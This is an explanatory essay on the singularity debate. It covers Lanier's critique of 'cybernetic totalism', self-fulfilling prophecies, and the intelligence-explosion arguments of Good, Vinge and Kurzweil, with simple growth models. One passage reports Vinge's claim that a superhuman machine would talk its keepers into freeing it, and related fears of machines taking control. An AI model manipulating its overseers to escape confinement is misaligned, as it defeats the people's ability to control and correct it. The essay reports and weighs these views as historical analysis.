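# The belief that computing is about to reach a critical point, and the argument that assuming machine autonomy brings it about

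## What the beliefs are and where the dispute began

Some technologists expect computing to merge with biology within a few decades, to reach a point after which machines improve themselves, and to take control of human affairs away from people. Critics reply that the forecast rests on a misunderstanding of computers, or that its believers treat it like a religion. Another objection is that people who assume technology runs itself stop steering it, and so bring about the loss of control they expected.

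These objections appeared together in September 2000 on Edge, a website where scientists and writers publish essays and answer one another. There Jaron Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacked a group of interlocking beliefs that had no agreed name and that he called "cybernetic totalism". He listed six:

1. Patterns of information offer the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
2. People are no more than such patterns.
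3. Subjective experience does not exist, or is a side effect of no importance.
4. Darwin's account of biology, or something like it, is also the best account of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law, which Lanier stated as a doubling of computing speed for a given cost every year and a half or so, will improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, in the form of biotechnology and nanotechnology, until life and matter become as changeable as software. Computers are improving so quickly that they will overwhelm all other information processes, including people. At some moment, perhaps in about 2020, a new "criticality" will arrive, and to be human after it will be either impossible or very different from anything people can now know.

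The word "cybernetic" came from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who compared steering a ship with how a feedback device such as a thermostat governs a machine. Lanier admired the comparison but objected to people who treated it as the only one worth making, hence the word "totalism".

He wrote as an insider. Harvey Blume, in The American Prospect, introduced him as a prodigy of the mid-1980s who coined the term "virtual reality" in his twenties and started VPL, the first business to try to build it. By 2000 he was lead scientist of the National Tele-Immersion Initiative, a project to let people in different places meet in one simulated room over the internet. He called the essay half a manifesto because it contained only the attack. The missing half would have described a humane computer culture that he saw growing largely outside the technological elite, and he did not want readers to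 think he had given up on digital technology. The creed worried him partly because the people who believed it were largely the same people who built the machines everyone else used.

Lanier named three sources for the sixth belief: the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999; the roboticist Hans Moravec; and Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology. Lanier thought their forecasts followed almost inevitably from a worldview that the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had stated most sharply, though he could not tell whether either man accepted the forecasts. In a short reply on Edge, Dennett told Lanier to "grow up and do some real criticism", as quoted in *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*, a mailing-list post by Du Pasquier (2002). According to the same post, Dennett, whom Lanier counted among the leading totalists,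 also dismissed one of the movement's favourite hopes, that cell repair would soon bring physical immortality, as a foolish fantasy that underestimates the complexity of life.

Kurzweil does not fit the list neatly either. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) refused the label, complained that the essay misdescribed his views, and sided with Lanier on the third belief: he considered consciousness the most important question about what exists. The six beliefs are an opponent's description, and nobody had endorsed all of them. Still, people close to the movement recognised what it described. On the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Lanier's losing his edge?*, praised the essay as an excellent summary of the phenomenon but predicted that Lanier's name for it would never catch on. Fehlinger (2000), in *A harrumph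 at the Singularity*, noted that the mailing list already had its own name for it, "Singularitarian thinking". Sandberg (2000), in *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"*, was less impressed by the essay but granted that much of the writing on the subject, including some of his own, was badly thought out.

Lanier asked readers to judge his case against the sixth belief separately from his case against the other five. This is reasonable because a person can think that minds are information processing and still doubt that computers will soon overtake people. Evidence about machines can also support or undermine that forecast, whatever one thinks about consciousness.

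### Critical point and singularity

Lanier did not define "criticality". The word comes from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction becomes critical once each atom that splits causes, on average, one more to split. The corresponding point in computing is when improvements in machines lead to enough further improvement to keep the process going without added human effort.

The critical point is where the feedback factor, r, reaches 1. Suppose that one unit of improvement in computers leads to r further units, because better computers help to build the next ones. If r is 0.5, the first unit leads to half a unit, that half leads to a quarter, and the total never exceeds two units. If r is 1, each round of improvement is as large as the one before it, and if r is above 1, each round is larger.

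Believers usually expect the critical point to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. Lanier described this as computers becoming smart enough to design their own successors, with each generation arriving faster than the last. He objected that somebody would first have to write the software that starts the process. Recursive self-improvement does not by itself imply a critical point. Machines may help design their successors for decades while r stays well below 1, with most of the progress still coming from people.

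"Singularity" refers to what is supposed to come after the critical point, a period in which machine intelligence changes human life beyond what people can now foresee. Writers define it differently. Kurzweil took it to be the time when nonbiological intelligence, though derived from biological intelligence, dominates the purely biological kind. The critical point and the singularity could in principle happen independently. Feedback might pass the threshold and then stall for lack of chips, electricity or ideas before daily life had changed much. Machines might also overtake people through ordinary engineering, with human researchers doing the essential work throughout.

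Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, recalled a talk in Atlanta at which Kurzweil showed a series of growth curves and called them a "countdown" to a singularity about a quarter of the way into the century. Kurzweil denied holding that view. In July 2001 he predicted that a thousand dollars' worth of hardware would match the human brain in 2020, that the software would follow in about 2030, and that the singularity would come perhaps in 2040 or 2050. If his account is accurate, the 2020 date in Lanier's sixth belief applies to hardware, and the passing of that year doesn't show whether the rest of Kurzweil's timetable is right.

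### Determinism and the two senses of autonomy

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows a fixed course and that society adapts to it. Lanier accepted something close to part of this view. He expected technology to bring "huge and sudden changes" in the near future, but he denied that the course was fixed, because particular people, doing particular things, would be responsible for whatever happened. Kurzweil's position is also mixed. He wrote that the exponential pace of evolution, in which he included technology, would continue, but that no particular story of the twenty-first century was inevitable.

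People who discuss determinism often call technology "autonomous", a word with two easily confused meanings. The idea of autonomous technology is that technology as a whole develops by its own logic, outside human control. An autonomous machine is a particular system that chooses and carries out steps without a person directing each one.

Either can exist without the other. Kurzweil mentions software that lands aircraft. It acts by itself for some minutes, yet a regulator could ban it tomorrow, and its existence doesn't show whether anyone controls the direction of aviation. Cars and freeways are an example of the reverse. Lanier's postscript lists them as a case of "lock-in", his word for the way an established system blocks its replacements. The cars people could buy in 2000 all needed a driver. Even so, residents of a city laid out around roads may find it very hard to choose anything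 else, and could fairly feel that the technology determines their choices.

Lanier's conclusion uses both meanings in successive sentences. He first calls treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", referring to technology at large. He then equates "machine autonomy" with people giving up their responsibility. The second statement might be true of a bank that lets a program decide its loans and false of technology in general, or the reverse, so each needs its own evidence.

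### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

In sociology, a self-fulfilling prophecy is a description of a situation that is false at first but becomes true because people act on it. Merton (1948) defined the term this way in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, building on a remark by the sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences."

He illustrates this with an invented bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is flourishing and can pay out a large part of its resources quickly. One Wednesday its president notices an odd midweek queue of factory workers at the tellers' windows. A rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. Depositors hurry to withdraw their savings, the growing lines alarm others, and by the next day the bank really is ruined. Without the rumour it would have survived for many years.

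Merton thought this pattern occurred only in human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit, but two nations that both believe war "inevitable" may arm against each other until war comes. He also saw that the error is hard to correct, because once the bank has failed, whoever spread the rumour can point to the failure as proof of having been right.

Merton distinguished a self-fulfilling prophecy from a forecast that was simply correct by looking for places where the behaviour had changed. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and of many jobs, thousands of Black workers had then taken work from employers during strikes. Merton wrote that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers,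 so the exclusion had produced the strikebreaking that its defenders cited to justify it.

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) later turned this reasoning into a test with two conditions. The belief must lead to behaviour that makes it true, so that a different belief would have produced a different outcome. At least some of those involved must also get the causal order wrong, thinking that they had merely noticed how things already were. Driving on the left in Britain fails the second condition, since all drivers know that each of them keeps left because the others do.

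Biggs also loosened Merton's requirement that the initial belief be false. He allows beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", because sometimes there is no prior fact for a belief to get wrong. Forecasts about machines that nobody has yet built are often of this kind, unlike a rumour that a solvent bank is failing, which is false from the start. Biggs discusses social theories such as Marxism, which predicts that capitalism will end in revolution. If enough people believe the theory, they may start one. They partly understand their own role, yet Biggs doubts that they would act on the theory unless they were convinced that it expressed some underlying truth. An engineer who predicts thinking machines and then spends a career building them is in much the same position, and whether to call this a self-fulfilling prophecy is a matter of judgement.

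A prediction can also change behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may prove wrong because it persuades drivers to stay at home. Biggs observes that researchers have given self-defeating predictions little attention. They matter here because many predictions about powerful machines are warnings, and people usually issue warnings hoping to be proved wrong.

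### Three questions that readers confuse

Arguments about the critical point tend to mix up the questions of whether it is near, whether it would be good, and whether believing in it helps to cause it. The first people in the dispute combined their answers to these questions in quite different ways.

Kurzweil thought the decisive changes were a few decades away. He expected them to bring serious new dangers as well as benefits, but welcomed them on balance. He saw them as a continuation of evolution, which he described as moving in a "spiritual direction".

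Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, shared much of the forecast but drew the opposite conclusion. His article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" had appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. By Lanier's account, Joy accepted from Kurzweil and others that Moore's law would lead to autonomous machines, perhaps by 2020, and he feared that such machines would push humanity aside or that malicious people would use them to do vast harm. According to The American Prospect, he wanted limits on the development of nanotechnology. If his warning had led to those limits and they had worked, it would have succeeded as a self-defeating prediction, one that prevents what it predicts.

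Lanier did not expect a critical point soon, because he saw no sign that software was improving as hardware did. But he thought that faith in superintelligent machines would lead people to hand over their responsibility to machines that remained mediocre. People would then have less control, even though the machines were not much more capable than before.

Kurzweil answered the technical objections at length but did not address the charge that the belief was self-fulfilling. He did say he expected Lanier to agree that "our destiny is in our hands", and added that he counted technology as part of those hands.

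## The case that a critical point is near

The forecast that Lanier attacked in 2000 was about fifty years old and began among mathematicians of the early computer age. The word "singularity" entered it through Ulam's (1958) obituary of a friend, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster change in technology and ways of life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people know them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value grows without limit.

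Ulam did not date his conversation with von Neumann or make clear which of them chose the word "singularity". He did not mention intelligent machines either. Von Neumann's 1955 Fortune essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, described a different crisis, in which technology had outgrown a planet too small and too poorly organised for it. Other people introduced the idea that machines themselves would drive the acceleration.

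### Turing's pile and Good's explosion

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered an objection he credited to Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on Charles Babbage's calculating engine. She held that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. Turing imagined someone "injecting" an idea into a machine, which responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He then compared the idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile, the early name for a nuclear reactor. The disturbance dies away in a small pile, but if the pile is large enough, it grows until it destroys the pile.

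Turing thought that most human minds are like the small pile, in that an idea presented to one of them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few are "supercritical" and may turn a single idea into a whole theory. He considered animals' minds definitely subcritical, and asked, without answering, whether anyone could make a supercritical machine. He warned that the passage was not a convincing argument and described it as "recitations tending to produce belief".

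Turing's threshold concerned how many new ideas each idea produces, which is not quite the feedback that later believers had in mind. A machine could pass it, as an inventive mathematician does, without ever designing a better machine. But Turing did see the difficulty that Lanier would raise fifty years later, that somebody has to write the software. He guessed that a machine would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to do well in his conversation test. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need fifty years to fill it. He therefore suggested writing a much simpler program, modelled on a child's mind, and teaching it the rest. A year later he went further, saying that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

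The statistician I. J. Good supplied the step in which machines design machines. In a 1959 IBM lecture that Stafforini quotes, he said that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Good (1962) sketched a route to this in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one to match the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good used "explosive" to mean only that science would advance far faster than it ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

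Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, then put the argument in its best-known form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build it before 2000. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but would not guess at the principles behind later machines, since machines would design those.

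### How much each machine must improve the next

Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion is too strong. His premises imply that such a machine could design a better one, but they don't establish how much better it would be or how hard the next step would be. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, machines could go on designing better machines forever, and the total gain would still never reach twice the first improvement.

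The feedback factor, r, makes the missing premise exact. One unit of improvement from people leads to r more units, then r², r³ and so on. Everything after the first unit is the whole series multiplied by r, so the total, S, equals 1 + rS, which gives S = 1/(1 − r). Feedback therefore multiplies the original gain by 2 when r is 0.5, by 10 when r is 0.9, and by 100 when r is 0.99.

The formula works only while r is below 1. When r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. At an r of 1.1, it is about 16 units after ten rounds and more than 1,100 after fifty.

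When r is 0.9, machines supply nine of every ten units of improvement, but improvement still dies out once people stop contributing. A laboratory could therefore truthfully credit machines with nine tenths of its progress and still be below the critical point. Near that point, r is hardest to measure and small errors matter most. The difference between 0.9 and 0.99 is easy to miss in practice, but it changes the final result tenfold.

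r could also change over time. If the easy improvements run out first, r could start above 1 and later drop below it, and the explosion would level off. Good considered a similar possibility in 1962, that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines would then be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, and would translate languages and write uninspired music and poetry. But he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make much progress on them.

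In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later recast Good's paragraph as an open problem about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", the use of intelligence to produce more intelligence. That is fairer than calling Good's argument a proof, because Good described a process that could run away but didn't establish the growth rate that would decide whether it does.

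### Shorter rounds, and growth that reaches infinity

The feedback factor r is measured per round of improvement, however long a round takes. If r is 1.1 and each round takes a decade, machines have passed the critical point, but few people would call the result an explosion. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made speed central in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He told a NASA symposium that once intelligence greater than human drives progress, that progress will include creating still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale".

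Suppose the first round of improvement takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on, so that infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If r, the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's, is 1 or more, improvement passes every limit before the two years are up. If r is 0.5 and the first round gains one unit, the total gain cannot exceed two units, and the shrinking rounds only make the machines approach that limit sooner. Unlimited improvement in a finite time therefore requires both an r of at least 1 and rounds that shrink fast enough.

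The same contrast appears when growth is continuous. Let I be machine intelligence on some scale, starting at 1, and let dI/dt be its speed of increase per year. In ordinary exponential growth, the speed is proportional to the level, for example dI/dt = 0.1 I. If machines' ability to improve themselves grows more than proportionally with their intelligence, the speed might instead follow the square of the level, dI/dt = 0.1 I². In both cases, the initial speed is 0.1 per year.

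| Years | dI/dt = 0.1 I | dI/dt = 0.1 I² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value |
| 100 | about 22,000 | – |

The exponential curve doubles about every seven years. It becomes enormous but is always finite. The other curve doubles in five years, then two and a half, then a year and a quarter, and so on. These intervals add up to ten years, so the curve grows without limit as the tenth year ends. (In algebra, I = 1/(1 − 0.1t), and the denominator reaches zero when t is 10.) No real machine can be infinitely intelligent, so some shortage or physical limit must make the second equation fail before then. Anyone who relies on such a curve has good reason to expect an upheaval by a certain date, but no basis for saying what happens then.

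Vinge called the event an "exponential runaway", yet his description of ever-shorter steps sounds more like the second curve. He did not commit to either, and his definition of the singularity doesn't require him to. He defined it as the point where "our models must be discarded", because people cannot predict what minds better than their own will do, and a large but finite jump in intelligence would be enough to reach it.

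He named four ways in which such minds might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates mostly on the steady improvement of hardware. He expected the software to be tricky and to involve many false starts, so machines would probably need hardware much more powerful than the brain before anyone got them to think.

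Nobody knew how much computing power it would take to match the brain. At a 1992 workshop run by the Thinking Machines Corporation, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would get there in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another thought a single neuron might do far more computing than people assumed, in which case computers could be too weak by a factor of ten billion.

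Vinge described what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. The world would have some very powerful machines, but "nothing would ever 'wake up'", and people would probably remember the period as a golden age and the end of progress.

But Vinge thought that if the singularity can happen, nobody can prevent it. He argued that even if every government feared it, each advance in automation offers such an economic, military or artistic advantage that a country forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got there first. This argument depends on human rivalry and doesn't require technology to have a will or logic of its own. It also assumes that rivals cannot make and enforce an agreement, which Vinge asserted without examining any past attempt.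 He did think people could influence how the change begins. "We are the initiators", he wrote, and compared the singularity to an avalanche that a small nudge can start.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge extrapolated from a few decades of hardware, but Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, claimed a trend that was a century old and did not depend on any particular kind of chip. He calculated how many instructions per second a thousand dollars, adjusted for inflation, bought with each of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a graph where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upwards. Speed for a given cost had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

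His explanation begins with the S-curve. A new technology improves slowly at first, then very quickly, and then levels off as engineers exhaust what the method can do. Vacuum tubes, the glass valves in early electronic computers, reached this stage when nobody could shrink them further and still keep the vacuum inside. The transistor replaced them, and it was not a small vacuum tube but a different device with its own S-curve. Kurzweil counted five of these technologies, which he called paradigms, in the history of computing:

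1. Electromechanical calculators, such as those that processed the 1890 United States census.
2. Machines built from relays, which are electrically operated switches. His example was the "Robinson", a British codebreaking machine of the Second World War.
3. Vacuum tubes, as in the computer that the broadcaster CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election.
4. Separate transistors, as in the computers for the first space launches.
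5. Integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Moore's law describes only this paradigm.

If each paradigm made computing a thousand times better and then stalled, five in a row would improve it by a factor of 10¹⁵, and over a long enough period the five S-curves would look like one continuous climb. If each paradigm also ran its course faster than the last, the climb would steepen. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over as the sixth paradigm.

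The argument depends most on the claim that a successor technology will always arrive in time. Kurzweil told Lanier that the pressure to find one increases as engineers see the current technology nearing its limits. Each generation of tools also helps to create the next. Engineers drew the first computers with pencil and paper, but by the time of Kurzweil's later Edge talk, they chose some high-level features and software worked out twelve further levels of the design. These are reasonable grounds for expecting a successor, but not for calling its arrival a law. The record contained four successful transitions, all in one field that Kurzweil had picked because it had improved so much.

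Critics of exponential forecasts often cite the rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil answered that technology grows by drawing on the accumulated order of earlier inventions and the variety of human ingenuity and markets, which are harder to exhaust. He accepted that matter and energy must eventually limit computing, but calculated that this limit would not matter for a century or more.

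He also wrote the feedback down as a model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows each year in proportion to V. The more people know, the faster they learn, always in the same proportion, and the result is ordinary exponential growth. He then added spending on computers, which was itself growing exponentially. Knowledge now grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by spending, so the growth rate rises exponentially too. This is the "double exponential" growth that he saw in his data. (The final formula he printed for the model has a slip in it, with the square of time in the exponent, which gives slower growth than his equations do.)

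The result depends heavily on the first assumption, which Kurzweil called conservative because inventions tend to multiply one another's effects. If computing power rose with the square of knowledge, the same model would reach infinity on a definite date, as in the right-hand column of the table. The model also has no separate term for human researchers, so it can't show whether computers could continue improving without them. The growth rate rises only because spending does. Kurzweil regarded the spending as another feedback loop, in which better computers attract more money. But people decide to spend that money, and a curve that depends on them continually increasing their investment is weak evidence that the process has become, or will become, independent of human effort.

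According to the curve Kurzweil fitted to the data, $1,000 worth of computing could do about one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second in 2000. Extended to 2100, the curve gives around 10⁵⁸ a second, which is absurdly large but still finite. Kurzweil described the singularity as the nearly vertical part of the curve, where technology "appears" to grow at infinite speed to people whose own minds have not improved, while the actual growth rates "remain finite". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) correctly traces the name to the point where a function goes to infinity, but Kurzweil did not claim that kind of growth.

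The confusion is understandable. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objected that Kurzweil's progress doubles in fourteen years, then in seven more, "and so on", which quickly becomes absurd. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only 28 years. But ordinary exponential growth can start in much the same way. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the figure Kurzweil used, then an amount of progress that would take twenty years at the starting rate takes about 12.5 years. The next equal amount takes 6.6 years. After that the intervals shrink more slowly, to 4.5 years and then 3.4, and their total has no limit.

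Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000 also rests on a doubling every decade. A steady doubling gives nearly 15,000 years, but he thought the doubling itself was speeding up. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2005) summary of a talk he gave that year, he used the same reasoning to say that the next hundred years would bring as much change as the last 20,000. These claims are much harder to check than the ones about how many calculations a thousand dollars buys, because there is no agreed way to measure a year's worth of progress.

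### From fast computers to intelligent ones

To turn the hardware trend into a date, Kurzweil estimated the computing power of the brain. He multiplied a hundred billion neurons by a thousand connections each and by two hundred calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He projected that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing power in about 2023, and as much as all human brains combined in about 2049.

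Kurzweil's forecast did not depend on an accurate estimate of the brain's computing power. If computing power doubles every year, an error of a factor of ten moves the date by little more than three years, and an error of a factor of a thousand moves it by about ten. This is probably the best reason for a believer's confidence. Arguing only that the brain is far more complicated than Kurzweil supposed would delay the forecast without refuting it. But this defence assumes that the doubling continues, and it covers only hardware.

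Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not enough. He planned to develop the software by scanning the brain in increasing detail and copying its methods. In his reply to Lanier, he pointed out that the human genome compresses to about 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. He concluded that the brain's starting design must be fairly simple, and that most of its final complexity comes from growth and learning. He described the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing and used the model to pick out one speaker against background noise. He also estimated that programmers' productivity was doubling about every six years. That growth is exponential but much slower than hardware's, so the estimate is almost as much evidence for Lanier's complaint about software as against it.

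The genome argument is suggestive but not decisive. A short set of instructions may still be very hard to discover, and the genome operates inside a living cell whose machinery the 23 million bytes do not describe. Kurzweil took from the argument a reason to think that nobody would have to write a mind line by line. Turing had hoped for the same thing when he proposed to educate a child machine.

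Kurzweil thought that once a machine reached the human level, it would "necessarily soar past it", because a computer can share what it has learned with billions of others, while a person who learns French cannot copy that knowledge into someone else's head. Electronic circuits were also millions of times faster than neurons. He has since set dates for the two stages and often repeated them. He predicts that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines. The later date falls in the middle of the range he gave Lanier in 2001.

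### The same forecast as a hope and as a fear

None of these arguments shows whether the outcome would be beneficial. In 1959, Good wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He opened his 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge thought that physical extinction was possible and perhaps not the worst outcome. He expected any attempt to confine a superhuman machine to fail, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually find "helpful advice" to give them that would set it free.

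Bill Joy made the fear famous with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because their products might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. A tiny machine or engineered organism that makes, on average, more than one working copy of itself starts a chain reaction in Turing's sense, and it could do terrible damage without being intelligent. Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should give up developing the technologies that are too dangerous and accept limits on the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

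Conference organisers liked to pair Joy with Kurzweil as pessimist and optimist, but Kurzweil found that he usually ended up defending Joy. He accepted Joy's forecast but opposed relinquishment. On one panel, a Nobel laureate dismissed Joy's fears because nobody would see self-replicating nanotechnology for a hundred years. Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was a reasonable estimate at the current rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so the same progress would take twenty-five years.

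Kurzweil and Joy even agreed that people as they now are would lose control. Technological progress would "literally get out of our control", Kurzweil wrote, and the belief that people have a hand on the plug would prove an illusion. He took comfort in a wider idea of who "we" are. He expected people to merge with their machines, so that the new intelligence would still belong to human civilisation, and he predicted that superhuman minds would appear to unenhanced people as "transcendent servants" who met their needs with a trivial part of their capacity. Joy did not want his descendants to depend on that. The two men disagreed about what should count as the survival of humanity and how far people can trust minds they do not understand, which evidence about computing speeds cannot settle.

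### The claim that it has begun

By 2026 some of the people running AI companies had begun to say that the singularity was already here. Elon Musk declared in January that it had begun, and in July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

Altman had explained his view in a 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. He described progress as one smooth exponential curve, which looks vertical to anyone facing forward and flat to anyone looking back. This is close to Kurzweil's picture and implies no sudden break. It also makes "now" hard to interpret, because an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere. Someone in 1990 or 2060 could look ahead, see a vertical rise, and announce that the singularity had arrived. To say that it has begun, a speaker needs a threshold, such as Vinge's greater-than-human intelligence or a feedback factor of 1. Musk announced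 it without giving one, so listeners have to choose their own.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a narrower claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This is the mechanism Good described, and it could be well under way even with r at 0.5. Although his own company is building the machines, Amodei, like Joy, treats the forecast as a reason for restraint, and he wanted companies to slow down.

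## The case that no critical point is near

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil could all point to rapidly improving hardware, but none of them could point to a program that designed better programs. Lanier based the technical part of *One Half a Manifesto* on that gap. He accepted that hardware was improving exponentially, and thought that in about thirty years a cheap consumer computer might be a million times faster than the one he was writing on. But he argued that programmers could not write software much better as computers got much faster, which he called the "Great Shame" of computer science. If anything, programs became slower and more bloated until they used up the added capacity of new chips. He conceded that this was a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved and engineers had learned to run larger databases.

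### An hour on the old laptop, overnight on the new one

Around 1990, Lanier had a laptop with a program that searched his files by content. To answer quickly, it first built an index of every file, which took about an hour. By 2000 his laptop was far faster and held far more, and he had to leave the indexing program running overnight.

He blamed this partly on mathematics, because doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. For example, a program that compares every file with every other file makes about 500,000 comparisons for a thousand files and about two million for two thousand. If the number of files doubles each time the computer's speed does, the program takes twice as long after every upgrade.

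Designing better machines may be a problem of this kind. Suppose machines of capability I supply I units of design effort a year, and reaching capability I takes I^β units in total. Then the effort needed for each year's progress, βI^(β−1) × dI/dt, equals I, so dI/dt = I^(2−β)/β.

- If β is 1, growth is exponential.
- If β is 2, dI/dt is always ½. Machines go on improving without human help, but never any faster.
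- If β is 3, each year's gain is smaller than the last.
- If β is less than 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time, like the steeper curve in the earlier table.

Lanier's observation about rising costs is a reason to expect a high β, but it doesn't tell anyone what β is.

It also explains little of what happened to his laptop, since indexing twice as much text takes only slightly more than twice as long. The mismatch between the laptop's parts explains it better. Lanier noted that hard disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. If a disk holds a hundred times as much and the computer reads it only twelve times faster, reading all of it takes about eight times as long, so a job that took an hour takes all night, even with a faster processor. A similar bottleneck could limit self-improving machines. If AI made nine tenths of the work of developing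 new machines instantaneous and the last tenth took as long as before, development would be only ten times faster.

Lanier also pointed to the "brittleness" of software, which "breaks before it bends", so one small error can stop a whole program. As a program grows, old code comes to dominate it, and programmers must handle many small incompatibilities between pieces that different people wrote for different purposes. Planning ahead would help, but Moore's law leaves less time for it because companies rush out new versions to use new chips. Lanier thought many of these failings might persist even if non-human agents wrote the code.

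Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped that a program that could change quickly would overcome these problems. They imagined a neural network, a program that learns from examples, running on the Linux operating system. Moore's law would make it so large and fast that it would have a flash of insight and rewrite the operating system. Lanier replied that in every known case, the layers of a system that change fast can't change very much. Germs quickly become resistant to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer can quickly write a new applet, a small program inside a web page, but it will be much like other applets.

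Lanier's evidence that software is intrinsically unwieldy, and not just because of human error, was an analogy with the slowness of evolution. He called this support "metaphorical" and did not claim to have proved the point. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could outrun these problems without "unforeseen intellectual achievements", but he left open the possibility that such achievements might come. If none came and hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years, he expected the maintenance of computers to occupy almost every living person, on "a planet of helpdesks". Better machines would then need more human effort to maintain, whereas a critical point requires them to need less.

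### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil told Lanier to try doing some real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that programs responded slowly because users kept demanding more from them, and that the delays would soon disappear if people were content with the old functions. He also denied that complex software had to be brittle, saying that the programs that landed aircraft and monitored patients in critical care hardly ever broke down. These examples are a good answer to Lanier's claim that reliable, complex software was "impossible", though Lanier had added that engineers could approximate it at great expense.

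Kurzweil's best example was speech recognition. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that had a 1,000-word vocabulary, needed three hours of training and could not process continuous speech. In 2001, $50 bought one that had a 100,000-word vocabulary, needed five minutes of training and could process continuous speech. In words per dollar, a crude measure, that is a ten-thousandfold improvement in sixteen years, or a doubling about every fourteen months. But Kurzweil thought that programmers' productivity doubled only about every six years, so most of the improvement probably came from faster chips and a larger market, not from better programming.

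Kurzweil based the six-year figure on forty years of developing software. Teams of three or four people at his company were doing in a few months work that, 25 years earlier, had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. If productivity doubled every six years, programmers in 2030 would be less than thirty times as productive as in 2001, while hardware that doubled every year would be more than 500 million times better. He still expected human-level software by 2030 because he thought programmers would copy the brain instead of inventing the software themselves. He described the brain as hundreds of regions with different designs, and he thought it conservative to expect detailed models of all of them within thirty years.

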